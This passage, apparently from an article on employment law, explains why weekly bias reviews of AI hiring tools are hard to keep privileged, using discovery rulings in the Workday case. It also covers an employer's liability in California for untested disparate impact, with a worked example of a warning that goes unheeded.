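That advice suits a separate legal analysis much better than a weekly review. The review serves a business purpose, because recruiters, the compliance officer and the vendor all need its results to decide whether to stop the tool. They couldn't do that if the lawyers kept the results to themselves. An employer that wanted to prove in court how carefully it had tested would also probably have to disclose what the tests found.

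Confidentiality also does not shield the underlying facts. In the same ruling, the court ordered Workday to produce workforce reports it prepares for federal agencies, because Workday uses its own tools and the reports could show what it knew about disparities. The plaintiffs later filed their statistics in September without the bias-testing data.

Employers that aren't being sued may also have to produce records. The judge refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, which the customers own under Workday's contract, according to CDF Labor Law (2026). The plaintiffs had already subpoenaed third parties, some of which told them to get the data from Workday.

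Avoiding the review is risky too. In California, a lack of testing can be evidence against an employer, and an employer can be liable for disparate impact it didn't know about. A warning that nobody acted on would look worst. Suppose the wrong-rejection rate doubles to 10%, the chart signals a problem, and a manager writes "keep monitoring" and leaves the tool running for another 13 weeks. By then it has wrongly rejected about 1,040 more people than usual, and the file shows when the manager could have stopped it. If the employer has a good reason to continue, such as evidence that the reviewers had changed their standard, someone should record the reason and the evidence the same day.
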